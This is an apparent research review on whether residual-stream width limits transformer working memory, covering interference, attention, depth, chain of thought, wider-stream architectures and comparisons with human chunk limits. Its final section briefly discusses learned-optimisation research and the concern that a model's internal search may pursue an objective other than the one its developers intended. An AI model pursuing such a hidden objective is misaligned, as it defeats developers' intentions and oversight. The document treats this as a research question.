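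Later values can't overwrite the residual vectors where the first value appeared, because positions in a transformer can't attend to later ones. The later values can interfere only at later positions, including the one where the model answers. The problem is therefore one of retrieval or readout, although a wider stream might still reduce interference at the answer. The model size figures are also uncertain. For example, Chattaraj and Raj assign the same estimate of 2.5 trillion parameters to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

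*Unable to Forget* (2025) had already shown that accuracy on the latest values falls steadily as the logarithm of the amount of interference increases, and interpreted this as a sign of finite representational capacity. The errors that Chattaraj and Raj found suggest a different explanation, because a model that answers with an earlier value still has access to the category's values and has picked the wrong one. Training may also contribute, if ordinary text gives models little practice at ignoring hundreds of outdated values.

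### A test that changes only width

In a standard transformer, every layer reads and writes the whole stream, so widening the stream also enlarges the layers. *Hierarchical Residuals* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that separates the width of the stream from the size of the layers. Layers form blocks, and a wide stream runs between the blocks. At the start of each block, a learned matrix compresses the wide stream into a narrower vector, which the layers process as usual. A second matrix converts the block's output back to the full width and adds it to the wide stream.

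Wang and colleagues varied the width of the outer stream while keeping the layers at width 768. Doubling the stream's width lowered the loss from 3.157 to 3.130, and tripling or quadrupling it brought little further gain. An outer stream narrower than the layers did no better than a control without the extra stream. A wider stream between blocks therefore helps a model predict text, up to a point. However, they measured only loss and general benchmarks, not memory.

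The same design could test memory. Researchers would train models on identical data with identical layers, and vary only the width of the outer stream. They would also need a control model that keeps the original width but has the same number of extra parameters elsewhere. Each layer would still work on 768 numbers, so this experiment would measure how much a model can carry between blocks. To measure how much a layer can use, researchers would need a second set of models whose layers read more of the stream at once.

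The memory task should also require several items at the same position. Recalling Omar's task needs only one pair, but adding up five people's scores without writing anything down needs several values, or at least a running total. Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend varying the number of pairs while keeping the text length and the tested pair's position fixed, so that longer texts don't affect the result.

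The four explanations would then predict different outcomes. If storage width is the limit, wider models should handle more items even after every model has been trained on the task. If training is the limit, training on the task should remove most of the difference between narrow and wide models. Repeating Gong's interventions at each width would help separate the other two explanations, retrieval and interference. If sharper attention helps narrow and wide models equally, the problem is retrieval. If a wider stream works by reducing interference, removing distracting content should help the wider models less.

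The task also has to be hard enough to exceed the narrowest model's capacity. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a small experiment that varied the width from 60 to 240 on the same task. The networks used about the same number of dimensions at each width, presumably because even the narrowest had more than the task required. A test of the capacity claim would need to add items until the narrowest model fails even after training, and then check whether a wider one succeeds.

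## Can attention, depth and written reasoning make up for limited width?

A transformer can reduce how much a residual vector must hold at once by using attention to fetch information from earlier tokens, producing intermediate results one after another in successive layers, or writing them down as text. Designers have also built models with larger residual streams, and these models predict text somewhat better.

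### Fetching information again

A small experiment with toy transformers tested whether narrowing the residual stream makes a model forget. The models learned to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, in which each symbol depends on a hidden state that changes as the sequence goes on. The experimenter added a random coin flip that affected the hidden state for a while and then became irrelevant. The transformers kept the result in the stream long afterwards, although a model that kept only what it needed would have dropped it. Removing the result after it became irrelevant made no difference to their predictions, but removing it while it still mattered sharply increased their errors.

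Narrowing the stream alone did not make the models lose information about the coin. The experimenter suggested that a narrow stream isn't a true memory bottleneck, because attention can recompute the result from earlier tokens. But the small amount of room one coin takes up may also explain the result. When the experimenter used many coins, spread over six periods, the narrower models did lose information, starting with the oldest coins. Attention could have recovered those coins from the text too, so a shortage of room better explains this loss. However, the models no longer needed the lost coins, so the experiment doesn't show that a narrow model fails when it needs several values at once.

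Large models also use attention to fetch contents from earlier tokens instead of carrying them along. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the residual stream throughout a user's message. Claude could often name the word when it later reported whether it had detected an implanted thought. Anthropic then switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads most specialised in copying J-space contents between tokens. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the specialised heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

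### What an earlier token can offer

Attention can fetch only what an earlier residual vector contained. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, set out how a layer computes the key and value that it stores for each token:

key = R · W_K · Norm(x)

value = W_V · Norm(x)

Here x is the residual vector that enters the layer at that token. The matrices W_K and W_V do not change after training, and R rotates the key by an amount that depends only on the token's position. Keys and values therefore contain no information beyond x and the position. Qasim and colleagues recomputed keys and values from the residual vectors in six models with up to 4 billion parameters. They matched the stored ones exactly, except for some keys in one model.

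That model, Gemma 3-4B, has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, which take up 5 KB per token. Each of its 34 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token as keys and values, or 136 KB across all layers. At any one layer, later tokens therefore read fewer numbers from each earlier token than its residual vector contained. The total is 27 times the size of one residual vector because the model saves a separate record at every layer.

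Qasim and colleagues propose saving one residual vector per token and recomputing the rest when needed. Recovering a deep layer's keys from a vector saved at a lower layer means rerunning the layers in between. By the same logic, saving only the text would be enough, since the model computes everything else from it. They confirmed this by generating 30 tokens with each model, recomputing everything from scratch at every step, and getting the same output. The 5 KB figure therefore measures how much a computer has to save, not how many contents a model can use at once.

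There are also practical obstacles to recomputation. In 29 of Gemma's layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, and the keys depend on a token's place in that window. Recomputation that ignored this reduced the model's accuracy on HellaSwag from 49% to 25%, the same as guessing.

Another test in the same paper suggests that attention has few spare dimensions in the vectors it reads. In two small models, Qasim and colleagues cut the key and value projections from 64 dimensions to the strongest 32. This preserved more than 95% of their energy (the sum of the squared strengths), but at most 15% of the generated tokens still matched the originals. They did not train the models further after the cut, and doing so might recover some of the loss.

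### Using the same vector at different depths

Each layer can change the residual vector, so a model can use the same dimensions for different contents at different depths. This is how Claude's middle layers could together contain about six list words when only one or two were present at a single layer.

The same thing happens in arithmetic. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. The first reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the model's depth, the second at about 79%, and the third only in the final layers. All three numbers had begun to rise together before that, so the model did not hold them strictly one at a time, but it never needed all three at full strength.

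A single pass has a fixed number of layers, though, and some tasks use them up. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, make this argument about state tracking, which means updating a description of a situation as new information arrives. They write it as

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where sₜ is the state after step t and xₜ is the new information.

Suppose a text describes a ball under one of ten cups and then lists swaps between cups. A model that follows the ball has to know where it was before each swap. If the model works out the position after the first swap at layer 5, later tokens can use that result only above layer 5. The position after the second swap is therefore available at layer 6 at the earliest, and each further swap needs at least one more layer. A 36-layer model that works this way runs out of layers after about 30 swaps. Width hardly limits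 the model here, since the ball's position takes only 3.3 bits.

Some tasks don't have to be done one step at a time. A model can add up a list of numbers without computing every subtotal, because attention can combine many tokens in one step. For the cups, it can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, so 1,000 swaps need only ten rounds. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a number of layers proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient for a class of problems of length n. The proof doesn't show that training finds such solutions.

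The shortcut for the cups saves layers but takes up more of the stream. To combine swaps before the ball's position is available, the model has to record where every cup ends up. For ten cups, that takes about 22 bits, compared with 3.3 for the ball's position alone. This is still tiny compared with the raw capacity of a residual vector, but the number of bits grows quickly for more complicated situations. In some tasks, width and depth can therefore each make up for a shortage of the other.

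Results computed in deep layers are also hard to reuse. Mozer and colleagues describe a conversation in which Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first interpreted "bank" as a river bank, then said that Fred would probably find an ATM there. Lepori and colleagues' analysis of another model, Gemma2-9B, suggests why. In that model, "bank" was still ambiguous in the early layers, and only deeper layers represented it as a river bank. The early layers at later tokens couldn't access that result, so they started again from the ambiguous word. Newer models make this mistake much less often, according to Mozer and colleagues, but their early layers still can't use what deeper layers computed at earlier tokens.

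Running the same layers several times for each token adds steps but doesn't remove the limit, because each update must still happen deeper in the network than the one before. To track an arbitrary state indefinitely, a model needs a connection that carries results from one token to the next without moving them deeper, but then it can no longer process all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

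### Writing intermediate results down

Chain of thought provides such a connection. Each token a model writes enters the first layer at the next position, so the model can build on it with all its layers again.

Anthropic tested how far written reasoning reduces a model's dependence on the J-space. At every token, it removed the ten most active J-lens vectors in a range of layers. It kept any that matched the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would disrupt silent reasoning without blocking the answer. Removing vectors over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but left accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions essentially unchanged. Claude's performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, held up substantially better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

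Anthropic interprets this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. For example, if 12 boxes hold 6 pens each and 15 of the pens are broken, a model that directly answers how many pens work has to compute 72 internally before subtracting 15. If it first writes "12 × 6 = 72", it can read the 72 from its own text.

The experiment's design probably contributed to the difference. The ablation spares likely next tokens, so it spares "72" when Claude is about to write that number. When Claude answers directly, 72 is less likely to be among those tokens, and the ablation can remove it. This is consistent with Anthropic's interpretation, but it makes the size of the effect a poor measure of how far written reasoning can substitute for the J-space.

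The result also doesn't show that limited room is why models benefit from chain of thought. Anthropic removed contents from the J-space but did not test what happens when it fills up. A model with enough room would still benefit from chain of thought, because each written token lets it use all its layers again.

Written reasoning loses information because each token carries at most about 17 bits. When a model writes "river bank", it leaves out most of what its vectors contained about the scene. Some experimental models avoid this by feeding a whole vector back in as the next input instead of a token. A model may also fail to use what it has written. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses. It chose 42 in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Lack of storage can't explain this error, because the number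 was in the text.

They also object to relying on chain of thought for inferences that people make automatically. A person who reads about Fred's fishing trip understands "bank" to mean a river bank without deliberate reasoning, and a model that had to write out every such inference would be very inefficient.

### Giving the model a larger stream

*Residual Matrix Transformers* (Mak and Flanigan, 2025) widens the stream without enlarging the layers by replacing the residual vector with a matrix that works as an outer-product memory, an idea from the 1970s.

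To store a short data vector x, a layer multiplies every entry of a key vector q by every entry of x, which gives a table of numbers, and adds the table to the memory. These keys are learned weights that work as addresses within the memory, and are separate from the keys that attention computes for each token. After several such writes, the memory is

M = q₁x₁ᵀ + q₂x₂ᵀ + …

Reading it with a key r returns

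rᵀM = (r·q₁)x₁ᵀ + (r·q₂)x₂ᵀ + …

If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, reading with q₁ returns exactly x₁. If q₁ is (1, 0) and q₂ is (0.6, 0.8), the same read returns x₁ plus 0.6 times x₂. Items in the memory therefore interfere with each other as they do in a residual vector, but keys with more dimensions leave room for more directions that hardly overlap.

Lengthening the keys enlarges the memory without changing the size of the data vectors that the layers process. For a model the size of GPT-2 medium, doubling the stream in this way adds less than 1% to the parameters and computation. Doubling the stream in a standard transformer would roughly double both.

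Mak and Flanigan trained a 305-million-parameter model with a residual stream four times the usual size. It matched the loss of a 405-million-parameter transformer with 58% less computation and 41% fewer training tokens, but training took 4% longer because each step ran more slowly on their hardware. The design also replaces large attention matrices with short keys, so the larger stream doesn't account for all of the reductions.

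In a second experiment, Mak and Flanigan varied only the size of the stream, from 384 to 4,096 numbers, while the models' parameters and computation differed by less than 1%. The loss fell with every increase. The model with 4,096 numbers needed 25% fewer training tokens than the one with 768 to reach the same loss. When its stream was the same size as a transformer's, the new design had almost the same loss as the transformer (3.42 compared with 3.43), so the memory mechanism alone gave little benefit. By contrast, the hierarchical design that Wang, Lu and colleagues tested gained little from widening its outer stream beyond twice the width of its layers.

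Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, are the basis of designs with several parallel vectors, such as DeepSeek-V4. The number of vectors is typically no more than four, according to *GHC* (2026). If X is a table with one vector in each row, the update is

Xₗ = A·Xₗ₋₁ + wᵀ·Fₗ(r·Xₗ₋₁)

The weights r combine the rows into one input for the layer, the weights w decide how much of the output to add to each row, and A mixes the rows with one another. González-Martínez and colleagues point out that this also resembles an outer-product memory, with r and w as the keys. With four rows, each key has only four entries, so the outputs of dozens of layers have to share those four entries.

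Plain hyper-connections make training unstable because the model applies a mixing matrix at every layer. If each matrix enlarged the signal by 10%, the signal would grow about 300-fold over 60 layers. To prevent this, DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) requires that the matrices have no negative entries and that every row and column add up to one, so mixing only averages the vectors. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model family that uses a modified version of mHC with four vectors. Frac-Connections, another variant of hyper-connections, reduce memory use by splitting the stream into pieces, according to *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026).

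### Do the gains show that width was limiting?

*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that small models with four residual stream vectors mostly rely on one. That vector supplied most of each layer's input and received most of its output. From the fourth layer onward, it also contained most of the interpretable features identified. This suggests that the models may not have needed all the extra room.

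Mixing between the vectors was also largely unnecessary. Alimaskina and colleagues trained models that could mix them only at every sixth layer. Perplexity on text like the training data went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. The large model did clearly worse on one other dataset. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites other work that removed the mixing with little loss of quality.

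The extra room may still have value. The four vectors start as identical copies, so training may favor one early and then keep reinforcing it. When Alimaskina and colleagues let the copies differ slightly from the start, the models used them more evenly and predicted text better, with perplexity falling by 0.2 to 0.6 in three of four comparisons and by 1.8 in the fourth. This suggests that the original models had probably left useful capacity unused.

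Hyper-connections may also help for reasons other than the extra room they provide. In a standard stream, every earlier layer's output enters the sum with the same weight, whereas hyper-connections let a layer give more weight to the outputs that matter for the current token. González-Martínez and colleagues found that how a model organises its memory also matters. Their design, Linear Depth Memory, keeps the ordinary stream and adds a separate outer-product memory. When a layer writes to that memory, it stores only the difference between its output and what the memory would already return for the same key. At both sizes they tested, Linear Depth Memory predicted text better than a four-vector design or one in which layers attend to the outputs of earlier layers.

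Mak and Flanigan's experiment is the best evidence here that stream size limits models, because they changed almost nothing else. It supports a limit on how much information layers can pass to one another, at least in models the size of GPT-2 small. It is much weaker evidence for a limit like that of human working memory. The models' attention heads and MLP layers still received inputs of the original size, and the experiment measured how well the models predicted text, not how many items they could use at one token.

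## How closely does the limit resemble human chunk limits?

Cowan's estimate of about four chunks for human working memory is close to some counts from Claude, such as six unrelated list words across its middle layers. Similar numbers can have different causes, though, and psychologists disagree about what causes the human limit.

### Four accounts of the human limit

In a common memory test, a person sees several coloured bars at different angles. After a short delay, one bar reappears in grey, and the person picks its original colour on a colour wheel. The size of the error shows whether the person remembered the colour exactly, roughly or not at all. The main accounts of the limit predict different patterns of error.

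| Account | Why capacity is limited | What happens as bars are added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slots | Memory has a fixed number of places, each holding one item | Remembered colours stay precise, but beyond about four bars some answers are guesses |
| Resource | All items share one divisible supply | Every answer becomes less precise, with no fixed number at which guessing starts |
| Interference | Items, or the links between colours and bars, disturb one another | Errors rise, including answers that give another bar's colour |
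| Learning | The brain must learn what to store, where to put it and what to read back | Good choices become harder to learn, even if there is room for every item |

Experiments have supported both the slot and resource accounts. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, point out that very imprecise memories can look like guesses. Chunking also makes the two accounts harder to tell apart. Someone who merges two shades of blue into one slot remembers both less precisely but keeps a slot free for a pink bar. People's capacities differ largely because some people are better at filtering out distractions, which fits the interference and learning accounts better than a simple count of slots.

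### Networks with more slots than they could manage

Soni and Frank explored the learning account with a simulated brain circuit. Groups of neurons in its prefrontal cortex act as slots. Its basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, control whether each colour is stored, which slot is used and which slot is read when the question comes. The network has to learn these choices by trial and error, using a signal modelled on dopamine that strengthens recent choices after a good answer and weakens them after a bad one. In some networks, one slot could store a blend of a new colour and the most similar colour already in memory.

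This form of chunking made answers slightly less precise with two slots and two bars, but with three or four bars, chunking networks guessed less often than networks with two ordinary slots. They also recalled a red bar better when the other bars were similar shades of green, as expected if blending the greens frees a slot for the red.

Chunking still helped when the networks had four slots for four bars. In the most extreme comparison, chunking networks with two slots answered more precisely than ordinary networks with eight. However, they guessed slightly more often and gave no answer on about 24% of trials, compared with 12% for the eight-slot networks. Soni and Frank left the unanswered trials out of this comparison, so it shows better precision but not better memory in every respect.

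They explain the result by the difficulty of working out which choices deserve credit for a good answer. Suppose a network stores a colour in slot 1 but reads slot 2. The answer is wrong, so the signal weakens both choices, although storing the colour was right. If a network with n slots chooses at random, the chance that it keeps the first of N bars and then reads the right slot is

(n − 1)^(N−1) / n^N

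because each later bar must go into a different slot and the final reading must pick the right one. Soni and Frank argue that this chance falls as slots are added. For four bars, though, it is 6% with two slots, 11% with four and 8% with eight, so it falls only when there are more slots than bars, and not by much.

A second problem probably matters more. The eight-slot networks read an average of 2.5 slots at once, while the two-slot networks almost always read just one. Reading several slots mixed other colours into the answer, and if the answer was still close enough to earn a reward, the reward strengthened every reading that had contributed to it.

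Overloaded networks without chunking also began to leave slots empty, because unavoidable errors made them less likely to store anything. Soni and Frank compare this to brain recordings in which prefrontal activity rises with the number of items, then drops once there are too many.

The human prefrontal cortex has far more than four such groups of neurons, so Soni and Frank suggest that the limit is computational rather than anatomical. Their simulation shows that a learning problem can produce a limit even when there is spare capacity. It is weaker evidence about people, because they can do the colour task from a spoken instruction with little or no practice, while the networks trained on 50,000 trials.

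### Transformers with a similar learning problem

Transformers are a further test of the learning account because, with attention, they don't have to store the text. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) trained a transformer on a symbolic memory task and varied only how many symbols it had to keep track of at once. Learning became harder as that number rose. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

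*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) had already examined how a small transformer solves such a task. Some theories of working memory describe an input gate that controls what enters memory and an output gate that controls what a person reads from it. Traylor and colleagues found that the transformer's attention learned a similar division between input and output gating. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) expanded the study under the same title.

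The task has two registers, each holding one symbol. At each step, the model receives the name of a register, a symbol, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. It must output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. If register 1 holds K and the next step is "ignore, register 1, R", the right answer is "different", and register 1 still holds K.

Keys acted as the input gate. Symbols marked "ignore" received 0.4% of the final layer's attention, and symbols marked "store" received 87%. When Soni and colleagues replaced the keys for one step with keys from a text in which "store" had been changed to "ignore", attention moved away from that step's symbol in every test. Queries acted as the output gate, because replacing a query with one for the other register moved attention to that register's symbol.

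All standard transformers have keys and queries, but they don't always learn to use them as gates. In a control task, each register had its own symbols and the "ignore" instruction had a third set, so the model could do well without gates and did not develop them.

Adding a third register lowered accuracy to about 95%, and training for twice as long didn't help. The drop was small, since only 5 of the 20 two-register models had been perfect and the others had scored between 94% and 99.99%. But models that had first learned the two-register task exceeded 95% on three registers early in training. They had the same architecture, so limited capacity does not explain why the other models did worse.

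This supports the learning account, at least for very small models. Unlike the brain's input gate, though, the transformer's leaves an ignored symbol in the text, and the symbol's key only keeps later tokens from attending to it. The gate therefore protects the model from distraction but doesn't save any storage.

### What counts as one item

Global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop, inspired Anthropic's J-space experiments. According to the theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work in parallel and outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it.

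In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache see several similarities between the J-space and the global workspace. Both are selective and limited, and many other processes can read their contents. Both also support deliberate reasoning while routine work goes on elsewhere. For example, when Anthropic replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish.

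Dehaene and Naccache think that the count of about 25 active J-lens vectors overstates the J-space's capacity, because the method counts output tokens, some of which are redundant or describe different aspects of one object or scene. They suggest that the contents may be best understood as a single state of mind. After Anthropic added the word-list experiments, they put the capacity at one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

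These figures resemble human limits, but how closely depends on which limit one chooses. Dehaene and Naccache describe attention in the workspace as limited to one representation at a time, and working memory as holding three or four. One or two words per layer is close to the first figure, and six words across many layers is closer to the second. No experiment has shown that a layer corresponds to the workspace or that a stack of layers corresponds to working memory. The tasks also differ, because people in memory tests are trying to remember the items, while Claude was only reading a list.

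The two systems may also store their contents differently. J-space contents share the residual stream's dimensions with everything else, whereas the original workspace theory predicts dedicated neurons. Dehaene and Naccache say that, based on some recordings, the prefrontal cortex may use overlapping patterns too. If larger recordings confirm this, both systems would use superposition.

### Is a category a chunk?

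In psychology, chunking means recoding many items that each carry little information as fewer items that carry more, as *Hierarchical Chunking of Sequential Memory on Neuromorphic Architecture with Reduced Synaptic Plasticity* explains. For example, a person who remembers "BBC" can recover its three letters in order. When Claude had read a few animals from a list of 80, nearly all 80 appeared in the J-lens readout. This resembles chunking in that one category stands in for many words, but the readout also included animals Claude had not read.

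The animal category doesn't preserve its items in this way. The readout included animals that Claude had not yet read, so an animal's presence there doesn't show that Claude had read it. If Claude has read eight of the 80 animals, identifying those eight takes about 35 bits beyond knowing they are animals.

Some chunks do lose detail. In an example from Soni and Frank, a shopper remembers "dairy, bread and fruit" instead of milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas. "Animals" could be a chunk in this looser sense, but it should free up room for other items, as blending the greens did for the red bar. An experimenter could test this with lists that begin with "hammer", followed by either seven animals or seven unrelated words. If the animals form one chunk, "hammer" should stay in the readout longer with the animal list than with the unrelated one.

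The existing results don't look much like chunking. In lists with four categories, each category disappeared soon after the next one began, although four chunks should fit in a store that holds about six unrelated words. The old categories were probably no longer useful, so "topic" describes them better than "chunk". Claude can also use attention to look up the individual animals, whereas a person who remembered only "animals" would have lost them.

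### Sharp or gradual failure

Models' accuracy on memory tests usually falls gradually. Gong found a steady decline on N-back, and *Unable to Forget* reports no plateau as interference increases. This fits the resource and interference accounts better than the idea of a small number of perfect slots. But answers on these tests are either right or wrong, so unlike the colour wheel, they can't separate imprecise memories from guesses.

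Xiong and colleagues found that recency and the statistics of the items bias models' answers, as they do people's. Models that did better on memory tasks also tended to do better on general benchmarks, much as working memory is linked to general intelligence in people. That correlation is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because better training could improve both scores. The models that Chattaraj and Raj tested recalled first values better than the latest ones, so the recency effect depends on the task.

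Sharpness can also describe how a single content enters the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts "ignition", in which a stimulus that passes a threshold suddenly triggers widespread activity, while a weaker one dies away. They proposed showing a model an image at increasing contrast to see whether its J-space contents switch on suddenly.

In a related test with text, Anthropic completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the residual vector changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. When the blend was even, the vectors for individual prompts mostly settled on one country.

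This resembles ignition, although the part of the vector outside the J-space also switched, only slightly less sharply and in somewhat later layers. The switch is poor evidence about capacity because it involved two competing interpretations of one word, and a model could resolve such conflicts sharply while holding many other items.

### Doing two things at once

Concentrating on one task can delay people's awareness of something else by hundreds of milliseconds or prevent it altogether, as when they fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. One theory is that tasks conflict because they share representations. Claude showed no such conflict between two concepts, and only a moderate one between a concept and a calculation. Dehaene and Naccache regard the moderate conflict as a sign of limited capacity but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. The conflict probably reflects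 competition for processing rather than a shortage of slots.

They also proposed testing whether the J-space helps a model connect events across a gap. Animals can learn unconsciously that a signal predicts an event if the two overlap, but the theory holds that this learning requires conscious access when a second or two separates them. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" might always end with "river", with other words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space contents impaired Claude's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Attention can reach across a gap of any length, so the J-space may help Claude retrieve the first word as well as hold it.

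Their other proposals concern control and self-monitoring more than capacity. They suggest testing whether a model can use the pattern of a whole sequence when the most recent items suggest something else, looking for signals of confidence and error, and asking a model to avoid an obvious answer. Anthropic tried the last of these with sentences that implied a concept, such as France for a trip with croissants and the Louvre. Removing the concept's J-lens vector from the early J-space layers made Claude about five times as likely to give the answer it was supposed to avoid, but hardly affected its ability to name the concept when asked.

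### Recurrence, past input and practice

Loops between brain regions can keep a thought active for many cycles. A standard transformer has no such loops within a single pass, which Dehaene and Naccache consider a key difference. Successive layers and written reasoning partly make up for this. However, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that human thoughts can develop over time without passing through words.

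Access to past input is a larger difference. Human working memory degrades within seconds, while a transformer can still look up earlier tokens. People may have a partial equivalent. According to some theories, temporary changes in the connections between neurons can preserve an item after the neurons stop firing, until a cue reactivates it. Attention is mathematically related to this kind of memory, but transformers probably use it far more heavily and reliably than people do.

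Practice helps both people and transformers, but in different ways. *Resolving the Electroencephalographic Correlates of Rapid Goal-Directed Chunking in the Frontal-Parietal Network* describes how extended practice turns people's sequences of responses into single units. Training can eliminate a transformer's errors on a memory task, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' two-layer model. In the register experiments, training worked by teaching the model where to attend, and nothing suggests that the model learned larger chunks. Practice during a conversation has no lasting effect because the model's weights don't change.

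Transformers therefore resemble people more in what causes their errors than in how many items they can hold. In both, irrelevant items interfere with relevant ones, and learning what to ignore improves performance. There is no good evidence yet that transformers have a fixed limit of a few chunks. The similarities are also weak evidence that residual stream width limits working memory, because training can overcome some of these difficulties without widening the stream.

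## Why might limited width favour compact, reusable procedures?

The pressure claim depends on how many intermediate results a procedure needs at the same time. A value is live if the model has it to hand and still needs it. To find the cheaper of two shopping baskets, for example, a model can add up the first basket, keep its total live while adding up the second, and then compare the totals. The claim follows from four premises:

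1. Because the residual stream is narrow, a model can use only a few contents at one token.
2. Procedures that keep many values live therefore make more errors than procedures that keep few.
3. Training reduces errors, so it favours procedures with few live values.
4. A procedure that takes its input in a shared format can serve many tasks, so training settles on a few such procedures instead of many specialised ones.

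Trained models seem to hold few word-like contents at a token, but no experiment has shown that limited width is the reason. If it is, procedures that need many values at once should fail more often, unless the model can store some of them at earlier tokens and retrieve them when needed.

The bigger problem is that a procedure with few live values need not serve many tasks. Someone who has memorised a multiplication table up to 100 × 100 can answer 17 × 6 with almost no working memory, but the table has 10,000 entries. Long multiplication takes much less learning and works for any numbers, but it requires keeping track of partial results. In a transformer, the weights store procedures and the stream holds live values, so a narrow stream by itself favours the table, which needs fewer live values. The main exception is that inactive circuits can add noise to the stream, which gives a model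 some reason to store fewer of them.

### General-purpose search

The most ambitious form of the pressure claim predicts general-purpose search, a single routine that accepts many different goals and finds a plan for each. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a model that searches internally for outputs that score well on some objective. They worried that this objective might differ from the one the developers intended. They expected such models partly because of compression. A general method for finding a path takes much less space than a list of every turn through a long maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a model that can solve any maze, even after seeing only one.

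A forum post by johnswentworth (2022), *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that a general search routine can be reused on subproblems. Finding a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco is part of finding one from Los Angeles to Seattle, and it is the same kind of problem, so a routine that accepts any start and end can solve both. The post also argues that training is more likely to find compact procedures, because the fewer weights a procedure depends on, the more combinations of weights implement it. With ten weights that are each either on or off, 64 combinations implement a procedure that needs particular values for four of them, but only four combinations implement one that needs particular values for eight.

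These arguments concern how much of the weights a procedure takes up, not how many values it has to hold at once. Hubinger and colleagues predict that a preference for short descriptions favours search and that a limit on computing time works against it. They also mention a preference for low memory use, but do not say whether it would favour search. They expect a model that can save and recall intermediate results to be more likely to search, which counts against the pressure claim. A search has to keep track of its goal, the options it is considering and the best one so far, so a narrow stream makes searching harder.

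Varied tasks could also produce general procedures without any shortage of width. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model, in which training has P bits of selection to spend, and each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. There are N tasks, each of which needs its own solution. Training can spend f(x) bits on a search routine that supplies x bits to whichever task comes up, and it divides the rest among the tasks. Each task then receives

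(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 10 bits to build. With five tasks, training can give each task 200 bits by tuning specialised solutions or 100 bits by building search, so specialised solutions do better. With 100 tasks, search does better because it still gives each task 100 bits, while specialised solutions get only 10 bits each. This result does not depend on the width of the stream.

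The closest thing to a direct argument from limited activations is in the comments on johnswentworth's post. Ivan Vendrov objected that training with weight decay favours small weights, which need not mean short descriptions, and pointed out that subproblems favour a single search routine only in networks that can loop. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be closely related, and suggested that passing less information through a network leads it to learn fewer independent features. If a network receives 20 independent bits and passes only 10 to its deeper layers, those layers have less information to build features from. Bushnaq had not yet formalised this idea. Even if it is right, fewer features need not mean shared procedures, because a network can also use fewer features by doing some tasks badly.

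Limited working memory might still affect how a model searches. johnswentworth describes someone planning a trip to the shops who first finds a gap in a busy calendar, ignoring everything else, and then picks a shop close to where they will be then. Handling one constraint at a time requires keeping fewer values in memory at once than comparing many complete plans, so a narrow residual stream could favour it. But it also takes more steps, and the number of steps a transformer can take is also limited.

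### Few values or few steps

Suppose a model has to combine 16 numbers in pairs, then combine the eight results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This takes 15 operations.

A serial procedure does one operation at a time and finishes each part before starting the next. If it can fetch each input when needed, it never has more than five live values. It reaches five just before it combines the last two inputs, when it holds one result for inputs 1 to 8, one for inputs 9 to 12, one for inputs 13 and 14, and inputs 15 and 16.

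A parallel procedure does as many operations as possible at once. It needs only four steps, but has eight live values after the first.

| Inputs | Serial: steps | Serial: most live values | Parallel: steps | Parallel: live values after first step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 11 | 10 | 512 |

A narrow stream therefore favours the serial procedure, while having few layers favours the parallel one. With 16 inputs, depth is probably the tighter limit. If each value takes one feature, the parallel procedure's eight values are well below the rough limit of 37 for a width of 4,096, but the serial procedure's 15 steps would take at least 15 layers. With 1,024 inputs, neither procedure is likely to fit in a single pass.

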